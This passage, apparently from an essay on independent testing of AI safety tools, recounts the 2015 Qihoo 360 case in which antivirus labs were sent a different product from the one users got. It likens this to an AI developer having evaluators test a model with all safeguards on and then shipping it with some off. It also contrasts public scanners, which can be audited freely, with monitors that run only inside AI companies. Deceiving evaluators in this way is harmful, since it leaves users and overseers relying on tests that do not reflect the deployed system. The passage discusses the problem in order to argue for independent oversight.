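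Such tests work only if the tested product is the one people use. In 2015, AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them versions that relied on a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, which was switched off by default in the versions most users received. The three laboratories withdrew the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo's products that year. An AI developer could mislead people in the same way by having evaluators test a model with every safeguard on and then selling access to it with some off.

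The laboratories could catch Qihoo because they didn't need its permission to download the ordinary version. Free AI safety tools can also be tested without permission. Evron read the code of twelve scanners without needing anyone's consent, and before he published, the maintainers fixed many of the silent losses he had found. Anyone could test public harnesses and red-team tools this way today. An independent laboratory would need the company's permission to test a monitor that runs only inside OpenAI or Anthropic.
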